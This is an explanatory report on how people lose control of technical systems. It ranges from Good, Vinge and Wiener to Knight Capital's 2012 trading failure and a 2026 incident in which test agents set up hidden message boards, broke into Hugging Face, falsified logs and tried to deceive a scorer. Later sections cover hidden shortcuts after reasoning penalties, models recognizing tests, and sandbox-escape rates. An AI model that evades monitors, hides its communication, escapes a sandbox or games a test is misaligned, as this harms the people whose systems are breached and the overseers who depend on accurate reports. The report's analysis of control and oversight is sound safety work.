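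Faster research becomes a runaway only if the systems it produces speed it up again, by enough to overcome diminishing returns and other frictions. For example, if AI help has raised the pace to 1.7 times the original and each later generation of models adds half as much as the one before, the pace levels off at 2.4 times the original. If each generation adds at least as much as the last, the pace keeps rising. One year of acceleration is consistent with both. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Genewein and colleagues note that the automation of AI research has only just begun and that nobody knows when frictions will start to slow it.

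The share of AI research that AI leads cannot show whether a singularity is approaching, because it can rise to 100 percent while each generation of models brings a smaller improvement than the one before. A more informative measure would be how much each new model speeds up the research that produces its successor, with the number of people and computers held constant. AI companies keep adding both, so this effect is hard to isolate even with their own records.

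## What it would mean to lose control of a tool

In an intelligence explosion, machines would take over designing machines, and people would have to direct a process they no longer carried out. Good thought this might be possible if the first ultraintelligent machine were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The filmmaker James Barrat notes that people who quote Good often leave this clause out. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, he takes it as an admission that people would not know how to control such a machine and would have to learn how from the machine itself.

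### Control that rests on the machine's advice

Good's condition looks circular. People need the machine's advice on control in case it is not docile, but they can trust that advice only if it is. Similarly, a householder who knows nothing about locks needs somebody else to check that a new lock keeps out the locksmith who fitted it as well as everyone else.

People can control experts who know more than they do. A client who cannot understand a contract can ask a second lawyer to read it, and can dismiss the first. This works because the second lawyer is about as able as the first and has no reason to protect the first. The first ultraintelligent machine would have no equal to give a second opinion.

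People could still check some of its answers, because checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. It takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 times 97 is 8,051. Advice on how to control the machine is harder to check, because a safeguard may look sound until the machine tries to get around it. The condition is more useful if people ask for this advice early. A machine that is good at analyzing other machines, but not yet far beyond its makers, could propose safeguards for people to attack and test before anyone builds a stronger one, so control would depend on those tests rather than on trusting the machine.

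Good's earlier writings gave people a small role. In his 1959 lecture, he wrote that whether the explosion led to a utopia or to extermination would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so it was important to give them the aim of serving human beings. In 1962, he expected machines to make political and economic suggestions, partly to solve the overpopulation and unemployment they would cause. He wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, to prevent conflict between machines. But he also wrote that if America and Russia each built one, the two machines would presumably decide to connect themselves into one.

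The United Nations would then control a machine that had made its own most important arrangements. People might be very well served without being in control, just as an infant's needs shape its parents' whole day although the infant cannot correct any of their decisions.

Good later lost confidence. He had opened his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat found among Good's papers, he suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. He doubted that people would insist on a docile machine, but not that one could exist.

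### Vinge on rabbits and prisoners

A tool's user decides what it is for and how it is used. Vinge denied that Good's machine could be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because rabbits did not design people or choose what people would want. If the orthogonality thesis is right, a machine could be far more intelligent than its makers and still have the goal they intended. But the comparison does show how little the makers could do if they got the goal wrong, since rabbits have no means of correcting us.

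An older idea was to control such machines physically. According to Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". The engineer Eric Drexler proposed confining superhuman machines so that people could examine their results and use them safely.

Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house, with only limited data access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over several years, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set the prisoner free. At that ratio, five years of the prisoner's thinking take less than three minutes of the masters' time.

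In Vinge's example, speed gives the prisoner time to plan, but not information about the masters or a way to influence them. If the masters accept only mathematical proofs, and a simple program checks each one, even centuries of planning may not help. But nobody would build a superhuman machine only to produce proofs. Its owners would also want advice on medicine, business and war, and an economic plan leaves far more room for hidden effects than a proof does. The example therefore shows that safe confinement makes a machine less useful, but it doesn't show that confinement must fail.

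He made the same point about building rules into the machine. Rules strict enough to be safe would make it clearly less able than unrestricted versions, which competition would favor. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had already described this conflict in 1949, when he wrote, in a passage that Vice quotes, that every degree of independence given to a machine is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes". Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, compared the machine to a slave whose owner wants him to be both intelligent and subservient. He thought a clever Greek philosopher owned by a less intelligent Roman must often have dominated his master's actions instead of obeying his wishes.

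Bruiger (2018), in *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?*, concluded that the concept of artificial general intelligence contradicts itself, because its promoters want a tool but also want abilities that need no supervision and exceed human comprehension. For Bruiger, a tool carries its programmer's values, whereas a truly autonomous system would have its own. Current AI systems fit neither description well, because nobody writes values into a trained network's weights and the network does not maintain itself as an organism does. A system can also be capable without being independent. AlphaZero plays superhuman chess but does not choose its task. The conflict between ability and control arises with broad tasks, because instructions detailed enough to leave the machine no discretion would require the user to do most of the thinking.

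### Four losses in one firm

People lose control of a system when outcomes depend on it and they can no longer direct, correct or stop it. They can lose any of four things: the ability to explain what the system does, the ability to steer it, the ability to stop or replace it, and the role of setting its purpose.

A hypothetical firm sells payroll software that 300 companies use to pay 40,000 workers every Friday. AI agents write the code, other agents review it, and a small human staff runs the business.

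Suppose a worker's pay is $12 short and nobody at the firm can work out why. An agent offers a reason, but the staff can't tell whether it is the real cause or only a plausible one. They can no longer explain their product, but they can still get the error fixed by telling the agents the correct amount and checking the next payslip.

The staff can no longer steer the software when their corrections stop having the effects they want. For example, the agents fix the missing $12, but then another client's overtime pay comes out wrong. A week later the reviewing agents undo the fix, because their tests treat the old result as correct. The staff can still drop the software and offer their clients someone else's.

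The firm loses that option once it depends too heavily on the software. The engineers who knew the tax rules have left, no document lists the hundreds of special cases, and no rival product covers them. The staff could switch the system off at any time, but 40,000 people would go unpaid. A system that had copied itself onto other people's computers would also be hard to stop, because switching off one copy would leave the others running. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists human dependence, distributed systems and the difficulty of detecting a problem as reasons why an off switch may not be enough.

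Finally, suppose the agents also draft the firm's annual plan. They find that clients renew more often when it is hard to move their records elsewhere, so each plan adds a few more obstacles to moving them. The managers approve each plan because renewals are rising. After some years the software mainly serves to trap the firm's clients, though no person chose that aim. The managers could still reject the next plan, but in practice they no longer set the software's purpose, so it is no longer their tool in the full sense.

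These losses often occur together, but none of them guarantees the others. A bank may be unable to operate without an old program, even though its engineers understand every line of it. A hospital may be able to replace its scheduling system within a day and still not know why it produces the schedules it does.

### Wiener on machines too fast to correct

In a 1960 article, Wiener disputed the assumption that people can always intervene in a machine's operation because they made it. He allowed that people might eventually understand any machine they could build, but they might do so only after it had finished its task, when criticism would be useless. Similarly, a driver who reacts too slowly may hit a wall even though the brakes work.

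*What computers shouldn't do*, a set of lecture notes from the University of St Andrews, uses the chess computer Deep Blue as an example of a program whose workings people may know without knowing why it made a particular move. Its engineers could trace any move in principle, but doing so would take too long. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. Someone who read one position every second would need more than 1,100 years to go through them.

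Wiener compared the operator of such a machine to a patient with ataxia. The patient's muscles are healthy, but they send back no information about the position of the limbs, so the patient cannot stand. Control likewise requires both a means of acting and information about when to act. Without that information, people may not know "until too late, when to turn it off". His example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Unsold bottles might bankrupt the owner before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

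The bottle factory is slow by a computer's standards, and its owner could understand every machine in it, but he lacked a timely report on sales. He also gave the factory the wrong purpose, since he wanted profit but asked for bottles. Wiener warned that when people cannot intervene in time, they must make sure beforehand that the machine is pursuing what they want and not "a colorful imitation of it". He applied this to a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

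A checkers program could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of learning, and Wiener concluded that it had escaped completely effective control. This was some of his weaker evidence, because the programmer could no longer predict the program's moves but could still change it or switch it off.

Arthur Samuel, who wrote a famous checkers program of that kind at IBM, replied in the same journal four months later. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He thought that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from the programmer's. This addresses the fear that machines will rebel, but the bottle factory can ruin its owner without a will, because every unwanted bottle follows from the instruction he gave. Samuel's argument also applies less well to modern AI,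 because nobody specified in advance most of what a trained network does.

### Weizenbaum on programs nobody understands

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, was more concerned with opacity than with speed. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), he contrasted two kinds of program. Mathlab, which did applied mathematics, was based on explicit theories, so unless there was a programming error, a user who disputed a result was disputing a particular piece of mathematics. Many programs used by governments and armies, by contrast, were made of techniques that programmers had strung together until they worked. His examples were the systems that selected targets in Vietnam and the war games at the Pentagon.

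Weizenbaum's main complaint about patchworks was that they gave people no theory to agree or disagree with, and so no basis for challenging the machine's output. Rosenberg (1980), in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a thesis Weizenbaum supervised, quotes his conclusion that responsibility had "altogether evaporated". According to Rough Type's *Eliza's world*, Weizenbaum also wrote in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* that a computer becomes indispensable to any structure once it is thoroughly integrated with it. Being unable to explain a system and being unable to remove it can therefore make each other worse. The payroll firm, for example, could rebuild its software more easily if someone knew what the software did.

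Rosenberg refined the idea by arguing that whether a system is incomprehensible depends on who is using it and for what. Clerks who use an airline reservation system every day may understand it well enough to book seats, while the analysts who have to modify it may not understand it well enough to do so safely. People who depend on a system they cannot check must either redo its work themselves or accept whatever it produces. Rosenberg considered this the point at which reliance turns into unjustified trust.

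### Opaque things that people control

Medical practice suggests that people can control a tool without understanding how it works. Surgeons have used general anesthetics since the 1840s, and scientists still do not fully agree on how they cause unconsciousness. Psychiatrists prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled account of why it works. An effective dose of lithium is close to a poisonous one, so doctors measure the amount in the patient's blood and adjust the prescription. These blood tests give them the information that Wiener's ataxic patient lacked.

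Independent evidence also answers Weizenbaum's worry about responsibility, because it can give people a basis for disagreement when they have no explanation. A regulator who doubts a drug, for example, can use the results of a controlled trial to challenge its maker without a theory of how the drug works.

But this kind of control depends on conditions that AI systems may not meet. Old lithium trials still apply because the substance doesn't change, whereas the payroll agents may rewrite their program every week. Doctors usually see a bad reaction in some patients before they have treated everyone, but a faulty update can reach all 300 clients on the same Friday. An AI system might recognize a test and behave differently, which lithium cannot do. Doctors also have treatments other than lithium to offer.

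Opacity alone therefore does not destroy control. It becomes dangerous when people also lack timely feedback, stable behavior from the tool, or a way to stop using it, because these can make up for the missing explanation. The firm could restore much of its control without understanding the code by comparing a sample of payslips with independent calculations, releasing each change to a few clients first, and keeping a second product running.

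### Dennett on competence without comprehension

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought people were worrying about the wrong machines. According to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Is The Concern Artificial Intelligence — Or Autonomy?* (2017), he credited Charles Darwin and Alan Turing with much the same discovery, that competence does not require comprehension. Darwin showed this for natural selection, and Turing showed it for calculation, since a mechanical device with no insight can carry out any precisely specified calculation.

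Dennett (2015), in *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?*, argued that the real danger was "basically clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence", and that a takeover by superior machines was a distraction. He thought people would give up control in steps that each made sense. People don't do long sums by hand when a calculator is faster, or memorize train times they can look up on a phone. If a diagnostic system proves more reliable than any doctor, patients will want their doctors to follow it, and a doctor who overrules it risks a malpractice suit.

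Dennett saw nothing wrong with this as long as people did not overestimate the machines and kept their own skills from wasting away. But doctors can lose their skills even if they never overestimate the system. Suppose the system misdiagnoses 5 patients in 100 and a doctor working alone misdiagnoses 10. Doctors who cannot tell when they are right and the system is wrong do best by always deferring to it. After ten years of this they may be much worse at diagnosis, and when a new disease appears that the system misdiagnoses, few of them will be able to notice and correct the error.

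Dennett's warning has aged better than his description of the machines. AI systems have become much more capable since he wrote, and some networks now have internal representations that amount to functional understanding. Giving them authority "beyond their competence" is therefore a smaller risk on some tasks, though their uneven abilities make it easy to trust them on the wrong ones. Hassani (2026) similarly argues in *Artificial Intelligence as Monism* that the danger comes from institutions that behave as if the singularity had already happened and delegate important decisions to systems with narrow limits, not from the singularity itself.

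Dennett later restated the warning, in a passage quoted by Philosophy Break, writing that people would "over-estimate the comprehension of our latest thinking tools". On this view, people can lose control of a machine that understands nothing because they falsely believe it understands. The payroll staff might stop checking the agents' work because the agents explain tax law so fluently that checking seems pointless.

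### Shanahan on minds with no shared form of life

Even if machines came to understand a great deal, people might not understand them. Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked that if a lion could talk, we would not understand it. He thought that understanding depends on a shared form of life, which includes a creature's biology, values and culture. In *Satori Before Singularity*, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2012) suggested that an AI more sophisticated than any human would be even harder to understand than the lion.

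He imagined a society of AIs that regularly split into several minds and merge again, passing on their memories each time. Each could think connected thoughts between mergers, but the idea of a lasting self would mean little to it. Such an AI might say only "there is thought" instead of Descartes's "I think". It is unclear what threats or promises would mean to these minds, since both work partly because people expect to be around for the consequences. If the payroll agents merged like this, the firm could not ask the one that made last month's error to account for it.

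Shanahan thought it possible that only certain kinds of organization can support open-ended creativity, in which case any very intelligent mind would have something in common with ours and would not be wholly beyond us. He also suggested that an AI without a human sense of self might have no wish to improve itself or produce successors, which would stop the intelligence explosion early. He presented this as a possibility to explore, not a prediction, and doubted whether people have the concepts to understand all the alternatives.

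Language models complicate the comparison with the lion. They learned from human writing, so they can discuss hunger and embarrassment in familiar terms, but they have no bodies and have not lived the life those words describe. This makes them easier to talk to than a lion and perhaps easier to misjudge, since a familiar phrase may have a different cause than it would in a person. Control raises a narrower practical question, which is whether people can predict what a system will do when it matters. People can predict dogs and horses, whose form of life they only partly share, because generations of handlers have watched how the animals behave. They would have no such record for a mind that changed every few months.

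### Sudden loss and gradual loss

Vinge's escaping prisoner illustrates a sudden loss of control, while the payroll firm loses control gradually. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a sequence in which people transfer important authority to AI, their own influence erodes, and they then lose any realistic way to get it back. They call the result permanent human disempowerment if humanity as a whole can no longer influence its long-term future. This could happen even if people remained alive and prosperous.

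They stress that delegating does not by itself mean losing control. People who delegate may keep the right to decide, an alternative they can switch to, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Control depends on whether these would still work if people tried to use them. A firm knows it can do without the agents if it runs its payroll by hand one week a year, but not if it only has a written plan for doing so.

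The cost of going back can grow without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose returning to human engineers would cost the payroll firm one month's revenue in the first year, and twice as much each year after that. By the sixth year it would cost 32 months' revenue. Each year the managers can reasonably say that the software works well and that they can reconsider next year. A gradual loss of control like this leaves plenty of time to respond, which a sudden one may not, but nothing may ever prompt the managers to act.

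Competition adds pressure, because a firm that keeps expensive human engineers as a precaution may lose its clients to one that does not. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends this reasoning from firms to whole societies. Governments and companies have had to give some weight to people's interests because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems can fill those roles, that need weakens, and people may lose influence over these institutions without any machine seizing power. However, the argument holds only if votes, laws and property rights would not protect people well enough once their labor mattered less, and those protections are much stronger in some societies than in others.

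Sienicki and Sienicki express the general problem as a gap,

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where C_AI is what AI systems can do at time *t* and C_control is people's combined capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt them. They acknowledge that neither quantity has an agreed measure, and that a widening gap does not prove that control is inadequate. The formula also hides the difference between the two kinds of loss. In a sudden loss, C_AI jumps. In a gradual one, C_control may fall because people stop practicing, and the gap would widen even if AI made no further progress.

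### Whether anyone had control to lose

One objection is that nobody has ever controlled technology as a whole. In a 1977 passage that Rosenberg quotes, the political theorist Langdon Winner wrote that the connections among the parts of a technological society were "no longer comprehensible to anyone". People had to take on faith that the parts worked and that other specialists knew what they were doing. Weizenbaum's example of the microscope suggests that nobody controls the purposes a tool ends up serving either. Nobody in the seventeenth century could have foreseen that the microscope would help lead to the germ theory of disease and to Darwinism, and so weaken the authority of the Church.

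The objection is right that humanity never had overall control of its technology, but people had a great deal of local control. Someone could repair each machine, someone else could redesign it, and its owner could usually do without it. Users of the microscope chose what to look at and when to stop, even though they did not choose its effects on religion. A society without anyone in overall charge can still correct many of its mistakes if enough people can correct the parts they are responsible for. The payroll firm has lost this local control. If most firms, hospitals and government offices lost it too, that would be a real change rather than a continuation of the old condition.

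The objection is stronger against the idea of humanity losing control over technology's purpose, because no one ever set a purpose for technology in general. The idea makes more sense for particular institutions, and Weizenbaum described how the loss can begin there. He wrote that an ordinary person might ask whether large data banks are needed at all, while the technological question is what "electronic wizardry" will make them safe. He thought that whoever chooses the questions largely determines the answers. The payroll managers still answered the questions in each annual plan, but the agents had chosen those questions.

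### Which losses require a machine that understands

People can be unable to explain a system even if it understands nothing. Weizenbaum's patchworks were opaque, and the small network that learned modular addition was probably harder to explain while it still relied on memorized sums. A machine with more functional understanding may therefore sometimes be easier to explain, although a large model mixes too many methods for this to be a dependable rule.

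People can also lose control of a system that understands nothing, because it may act faster than they can respond, as Knight Capital's trading software did in 2012. A machine with functional understanding could also anticipate corrections and work around them, as Vinge's prisoner does.

Dependence can make any system impossible to stop. Dennett warned that society had become so reliant on the internet that a crash could cause disastrous panic, though he did not consider the internet an intelligent agent in the usual sense. A system can also spread beyond human control without being intelligent. Shanahan distinguished a superintelligent machine from a "super-powerful but stupid" one, such as a swarm of tiny self-copying devices that turn carbon into paperclips. But a system that finds new ways to keep running whenever people block the old ones needs some functional understanding of its situation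 and of the people trying to stop it.

People can let a system determine their purpose even if it has none of its own, although purpose might seem to be where understanding is most necessary. If managers adopt whatever aim raises a number on a screen, a simple program that predicts the number is enough. A machine would need general intelligence, in Müller and Cannon's sense, to examine its own goals and choose new ones, but not to pursue a goal that its owners never intended. Good observed that homing missiles behave as if they were motivated, and a missile that has locked on to the wrong ship endangers everyone aboard, whether or not it understands anything.

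None of the four losses requires conscious understanding. Functional understanding matters mainly because it affects whether people can reverse them. If a firm depends on a program that has no such understanding, it can plan to phase the program out over several years and the program will do nothing to prevent it, but a system that understood the plan could interfere.

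## Cases and measurements of opacity and lost control

People can lose the ability to explain a system, steer it, stop it, or set its purpose. The records of two failures, one at a stockbroker in 2012 and one at an AI company in 2026, are detailed enough to show which of these abilities the people in charge lost. A measurement from a training run at Google gives narrower evidence about how well people can tell what an AI system is doing from what it writes.

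### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On August 1, 2012, one of its programs made unintended trades for about 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million, slightly more than the figure MIRI cites. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a single server.

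The program was a router, which splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that ran it, but a technician missed one and nobody checked the work. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had counted the shares it traded so that it would stop when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and did not test the old function again. The new code reused a switch that had once turned that function on. When orders arrived with the switch set, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth ran the old function, which kept trading because it no longer detected when an order was complete. That server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second.

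Knight had the information it needed in places where no one could use it. Another part of its system detected that the orders were complete but did not send that information to the router. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. The main monitoring screen depended on someone watching it, did not display the firm's limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight's condition was close to that of Wiener's ataxic patient, whose muscles work but send back no information.

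The staff then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which reactivated the old function there too. If the loss built up evenly, the firm lost about $10 million a minute.

The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC's order also describes a warning from October 2011, when Knight mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send out bad orders.

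*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* argues that a system with enough access can have large effects even if it has little intelligence or understanding. Knight's router fits this well, since it had permission to trade but no representation of money or risk.

### The Hugging Face incident

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that a system of autonomous AI agents had broken into part of its internal network. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. It did not know whose agents they were, but five days later OpenAI announced that they were its own.

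According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures skill at breaking into software. In each task, an agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a hidden code. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. To find out what its models could do, OpenAI ran them without some of the safeguards it uses in its products.

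The trouble had started in May, when agents in training found ways to leave one another messages and reach the internet. One of OpenAI's teams noticed some of this late that month. On July 4 the agents' activity caused an outage of an internal service. The security team closed a weakness it knew about, rebuilt the service and allowed testing to resume. The rebuild also wiped the agents' message board, but the people leading the response did not know it existed.

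By July 8, agents in the new round of tests had set up another board. OpenAI invited two employees of METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research to investigate what followed. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents used the board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released.

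The tasks contributed to the behavior. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some agents also had budgets large enough to run for days, so they had time to look for ways to cheat.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion using a language model that sorts through its security data. It then used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. Safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out, so the company ran an openly available model on its own computers. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13, after they had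 been inside its systems for about two and a half days.

OpenAI still did not know that its agents were responsible. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data, Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Meanwhile the agents had turned to OpenAI's research network. A security alert on July 19 led the company to investigate and begin halting the tests. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI realized its tests were connected to the breach only when it contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials. OpenAI then isolated the research model and delayed its largest training runs.

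### What each company lost

Knight could not explain its router's behavior while it was happening, but could explain it later. People had written every line of the program, so investigators could trace the loss to one missed server and a change from 2005.

OpenAI's agents were harder to explain, although they wrote out their reasoning as they worked. The investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens long. They considered the job infeasible without AI and gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of its output. But Sol was one of the models under investigation. It made errors a careful person would not have made, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The investigators noticed no lies from Sol but could not rule them out. Their reliance on Sol resembles the circularity in Good's condition,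 where people depend on a machine to tell them how to control it. About 7 percent of the records also contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently as small experiments.

Both companies lost the ability to steer their systems. Knight's repair spread the fault to more servers because its staff had misjudged the problem. The router did nothing to get around the repair. OpenAI's agents looked for another route when one was closed, which requires some functional understanding of the obstacle, and the rebuilt service had a new message board within days.

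Knight and OpenAI could both stop their systems, but they did so late. Knight could have disconnected from the market at any time, but its staff had no procedure for deciding when to do so. OpenAI could have ended the tests on any day after July 8, but it did not know it needed to. Hugging Face could shut the agents out but had no way to switch them off.

Knight also kept control of its purpose, because nobody at the firm adopted the router's behavior as a goal. OpenAI kept control of its research program but not of the purpose of many individual runs, in which the agents pursued a passing score even though the company wanted to measure skill. Some agents then worked for the group at the expense of their own tasks. One wrote that its original task had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary". Others ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help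 other agents cheat.

The agents were also wrong about an important part of their situation. Within hours of finding one another, they had worked out how to produce the hidden code for any task. But they concluded from a public paper about the test that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the code. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores. Losing control of an AI system therefore does not require a machine that understands its situation correctly, since a partly correct picture, together with persistence and access, was enough in this case.

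### What people still dispute about the incident

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Many early reports said that the agents wanted to steal the answers, and OpenAI's account still calls looking up solutions online a primary driver. Wijk and colleagues' explanation fits the evidence better, because most of the agents already had the codes they needed. OpenAI's own description of the agents' reasoning about the scorer also supports it.

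People also disagree about whether the agents "went rogue". A critic quoted in SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* said the phrase shifts blame from the company to the model. An expert in Live Science's *No, OpenAI's model didn't go rogue when it hacked into HuggingFace* warned readers to separate technical evidence from marketing, because AI companies benefit from showing that their models are powerful. By contrast, *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face* argues against blaming the instructions, because the agents broke both the letter and the spirit of those instructions.

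Forlini points out that OpenAI has not published the exact instructions, but the outside investigators report that the instructions clearly told each agent to use only the intended flaw. The agents' writing also shows that many knew they had gone too far. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and another called it "clearly unethical". Of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack, more than 90 percent joined in, though a few refused and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. One agent paused over whether it had permission, then continued when another posted "GO".

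The agents therefore did not simply misread their instructions. That does not excuse OpenAI, which had set tasks that might be impossible, removed safeguards and missed early warnings. The company also found that training had rewarded similar cheating before the incident.

The independent investigation had limits too. OpenAI chose the dates and agreed to the questions, which excluded the quality of its safeguards and whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern. It could also remove confidential material, though the investigators said every important removal was disclosed. They did not see OpenAI's own report before it was published, so the two accounts' agreement on the main events is not simply the result of copying.

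### When training penalizes what a model writes

Investigators relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning. The agents worked hard to falsify records of their actions but made little effort to disguise their reasoning. OpenAI says that its current automatic monitoring of such reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But the company had improved its monitors using knowledge of this incident, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

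Training can also make written reasoning less revealing. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run at Google that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's reasoning. A shortcut is a way of getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them, which someone reading only the reasoning would miss, rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

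Suppose, for example, that a shortcut earns 1 point, and the training program subtracts 0.7 points if the model's reasoning mentions it. An honest attempt succeeds 40 percent of the time, so it earns 0.4 points on average. That is more than the 0.3 points for a shortcut the model mentions, but less than the 1 point for a shortcut it doesn't mention. Training strengthens whatever scores well, so it favors the unmentioned shortcut most, whether or not the model intends to hide anything.

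Google cites this result as a reason not to penalize what its models write in their reasoning. The result comes from one accidental run, so other models might change by more or less. But the mechanism is general enough that developers should not treat cleaner reasoning as proof of better behavior. Chan and colleagues report that recent generations of AI systems have become harder to oversee.

### Reading the network itself

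Researchers can also study the network itself instead of its output. A neuron is a unit that combines many incoming numbers into one outgoing number. On the standard view, most neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so looking at them one at a time reveals little. Researchers therefore trained a second network to find the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet.

If single neurons turned out to be easier to interpret than this, researchers could examine them directly and depend less on a second network, which sometimes finds patterns that the model does not use.

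Knowing what individual neurons do would still be only part of an explanation. Suppose an answer depends on a chain of 20 neurons, and researchers have a 0.9 probability of being able to interpret each one. If the probabilities are independent, the chance that they can interpret all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. They would also need to know how the neurons affect one another.

Even a complete explanation may come too late. Knight's engineers could have read every line of the router's code, but they could not find the fault while the firm was losing $10 million a minute. Readable neurons would help most with questions that people can study before they give a model access to anything important. One such question is whether the model has learned to recognize tests.

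### Models that recognize a test

Developers can test a model in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, and count how often it uses files or credentials from outside. If a newer model does this less often than an older one, it may be better behaved, or it may have detected the test and behaved well for that reason.

Suppose, as an extreme example, that an older model never suspects a test and leaves the sandbox in 40 percent of scenarios. Its successor suspects a test in 90 percent of scenarios and behaves perfectly in all of them. In the remaining 10 percent, it leaves the sandbox 40 percent of the time, just as the older model did. The overall rate falls from 40 percent to 4 percent, even though the successor behaves no better when it thinks its actions are real.

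Searching the model's written reasoning for suspicion would not settle whether it recognized the test, because a model can recognize a test without writing that it has. Google's training run shows why a lack of written suspicion is poor evidence that a model was unaware of being tested.

A better test would compare scenarios the model treats as likely tests with equally tempting ones it treats as real. Researchers could also look inside the network for signs of suspicion and try to suppress them. If the model still stayed in the sandbox, the low rate would be better evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

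### How often control fails, and for how long

The Hugging Face incident shows that control can fail without superintelligence, and the Knight Capital incident shows that it can fail without any intelligence at all. Estimating how often this happens is much harder. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. Calculating a rate would also require the total number of sessions, since 44 incidents would mean about one in 230 sessions if there were 10,000, but about one in 230,000 if there were 10 million. The count also leaves out failures that nobody noticed, and OpenAI took more than a week to notice its own.

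A large incident provides less evidence about how often such incidents begin than its size suggests. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face read one another's messages and copied one another's behavior, so they count as closer to one event than to 700 independent ones.

The rate also depends on the setup. After the incident, OpenAI repeated this kind of test with the instructions and surrounding software of its public ChatGPT product, and found that models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise the infrastructure around them. People who use ChatGPT therefore face a different risk from a company testing a research model without the same safeguards.

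Even a low escape rate can matter when a company runs many agents, as AI companies now do in their own research. If each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out, and 1,000 agents act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. If that agent can tell the others how it got out, the average rate is a poor guide to how many will follow. A sandbox test of one agent at a time would miss this risk.

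The cases provide even less evidence about whether a loss of control would last. Knight's ended in 45 minutes, and OpenAI's tests ran for about eleven days before the company began to stop them. In both cases, people still controlled the computers the system depended on. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that staff who receive one of its most serious alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That would have been quick enough for an intrusion that took days, but at Knight's average rate of loss, half an hour would have cost about $300 million. OpenAI hopes eventually to let software shut down severe cases automatically, which would be faster but would give people less say in the decision.

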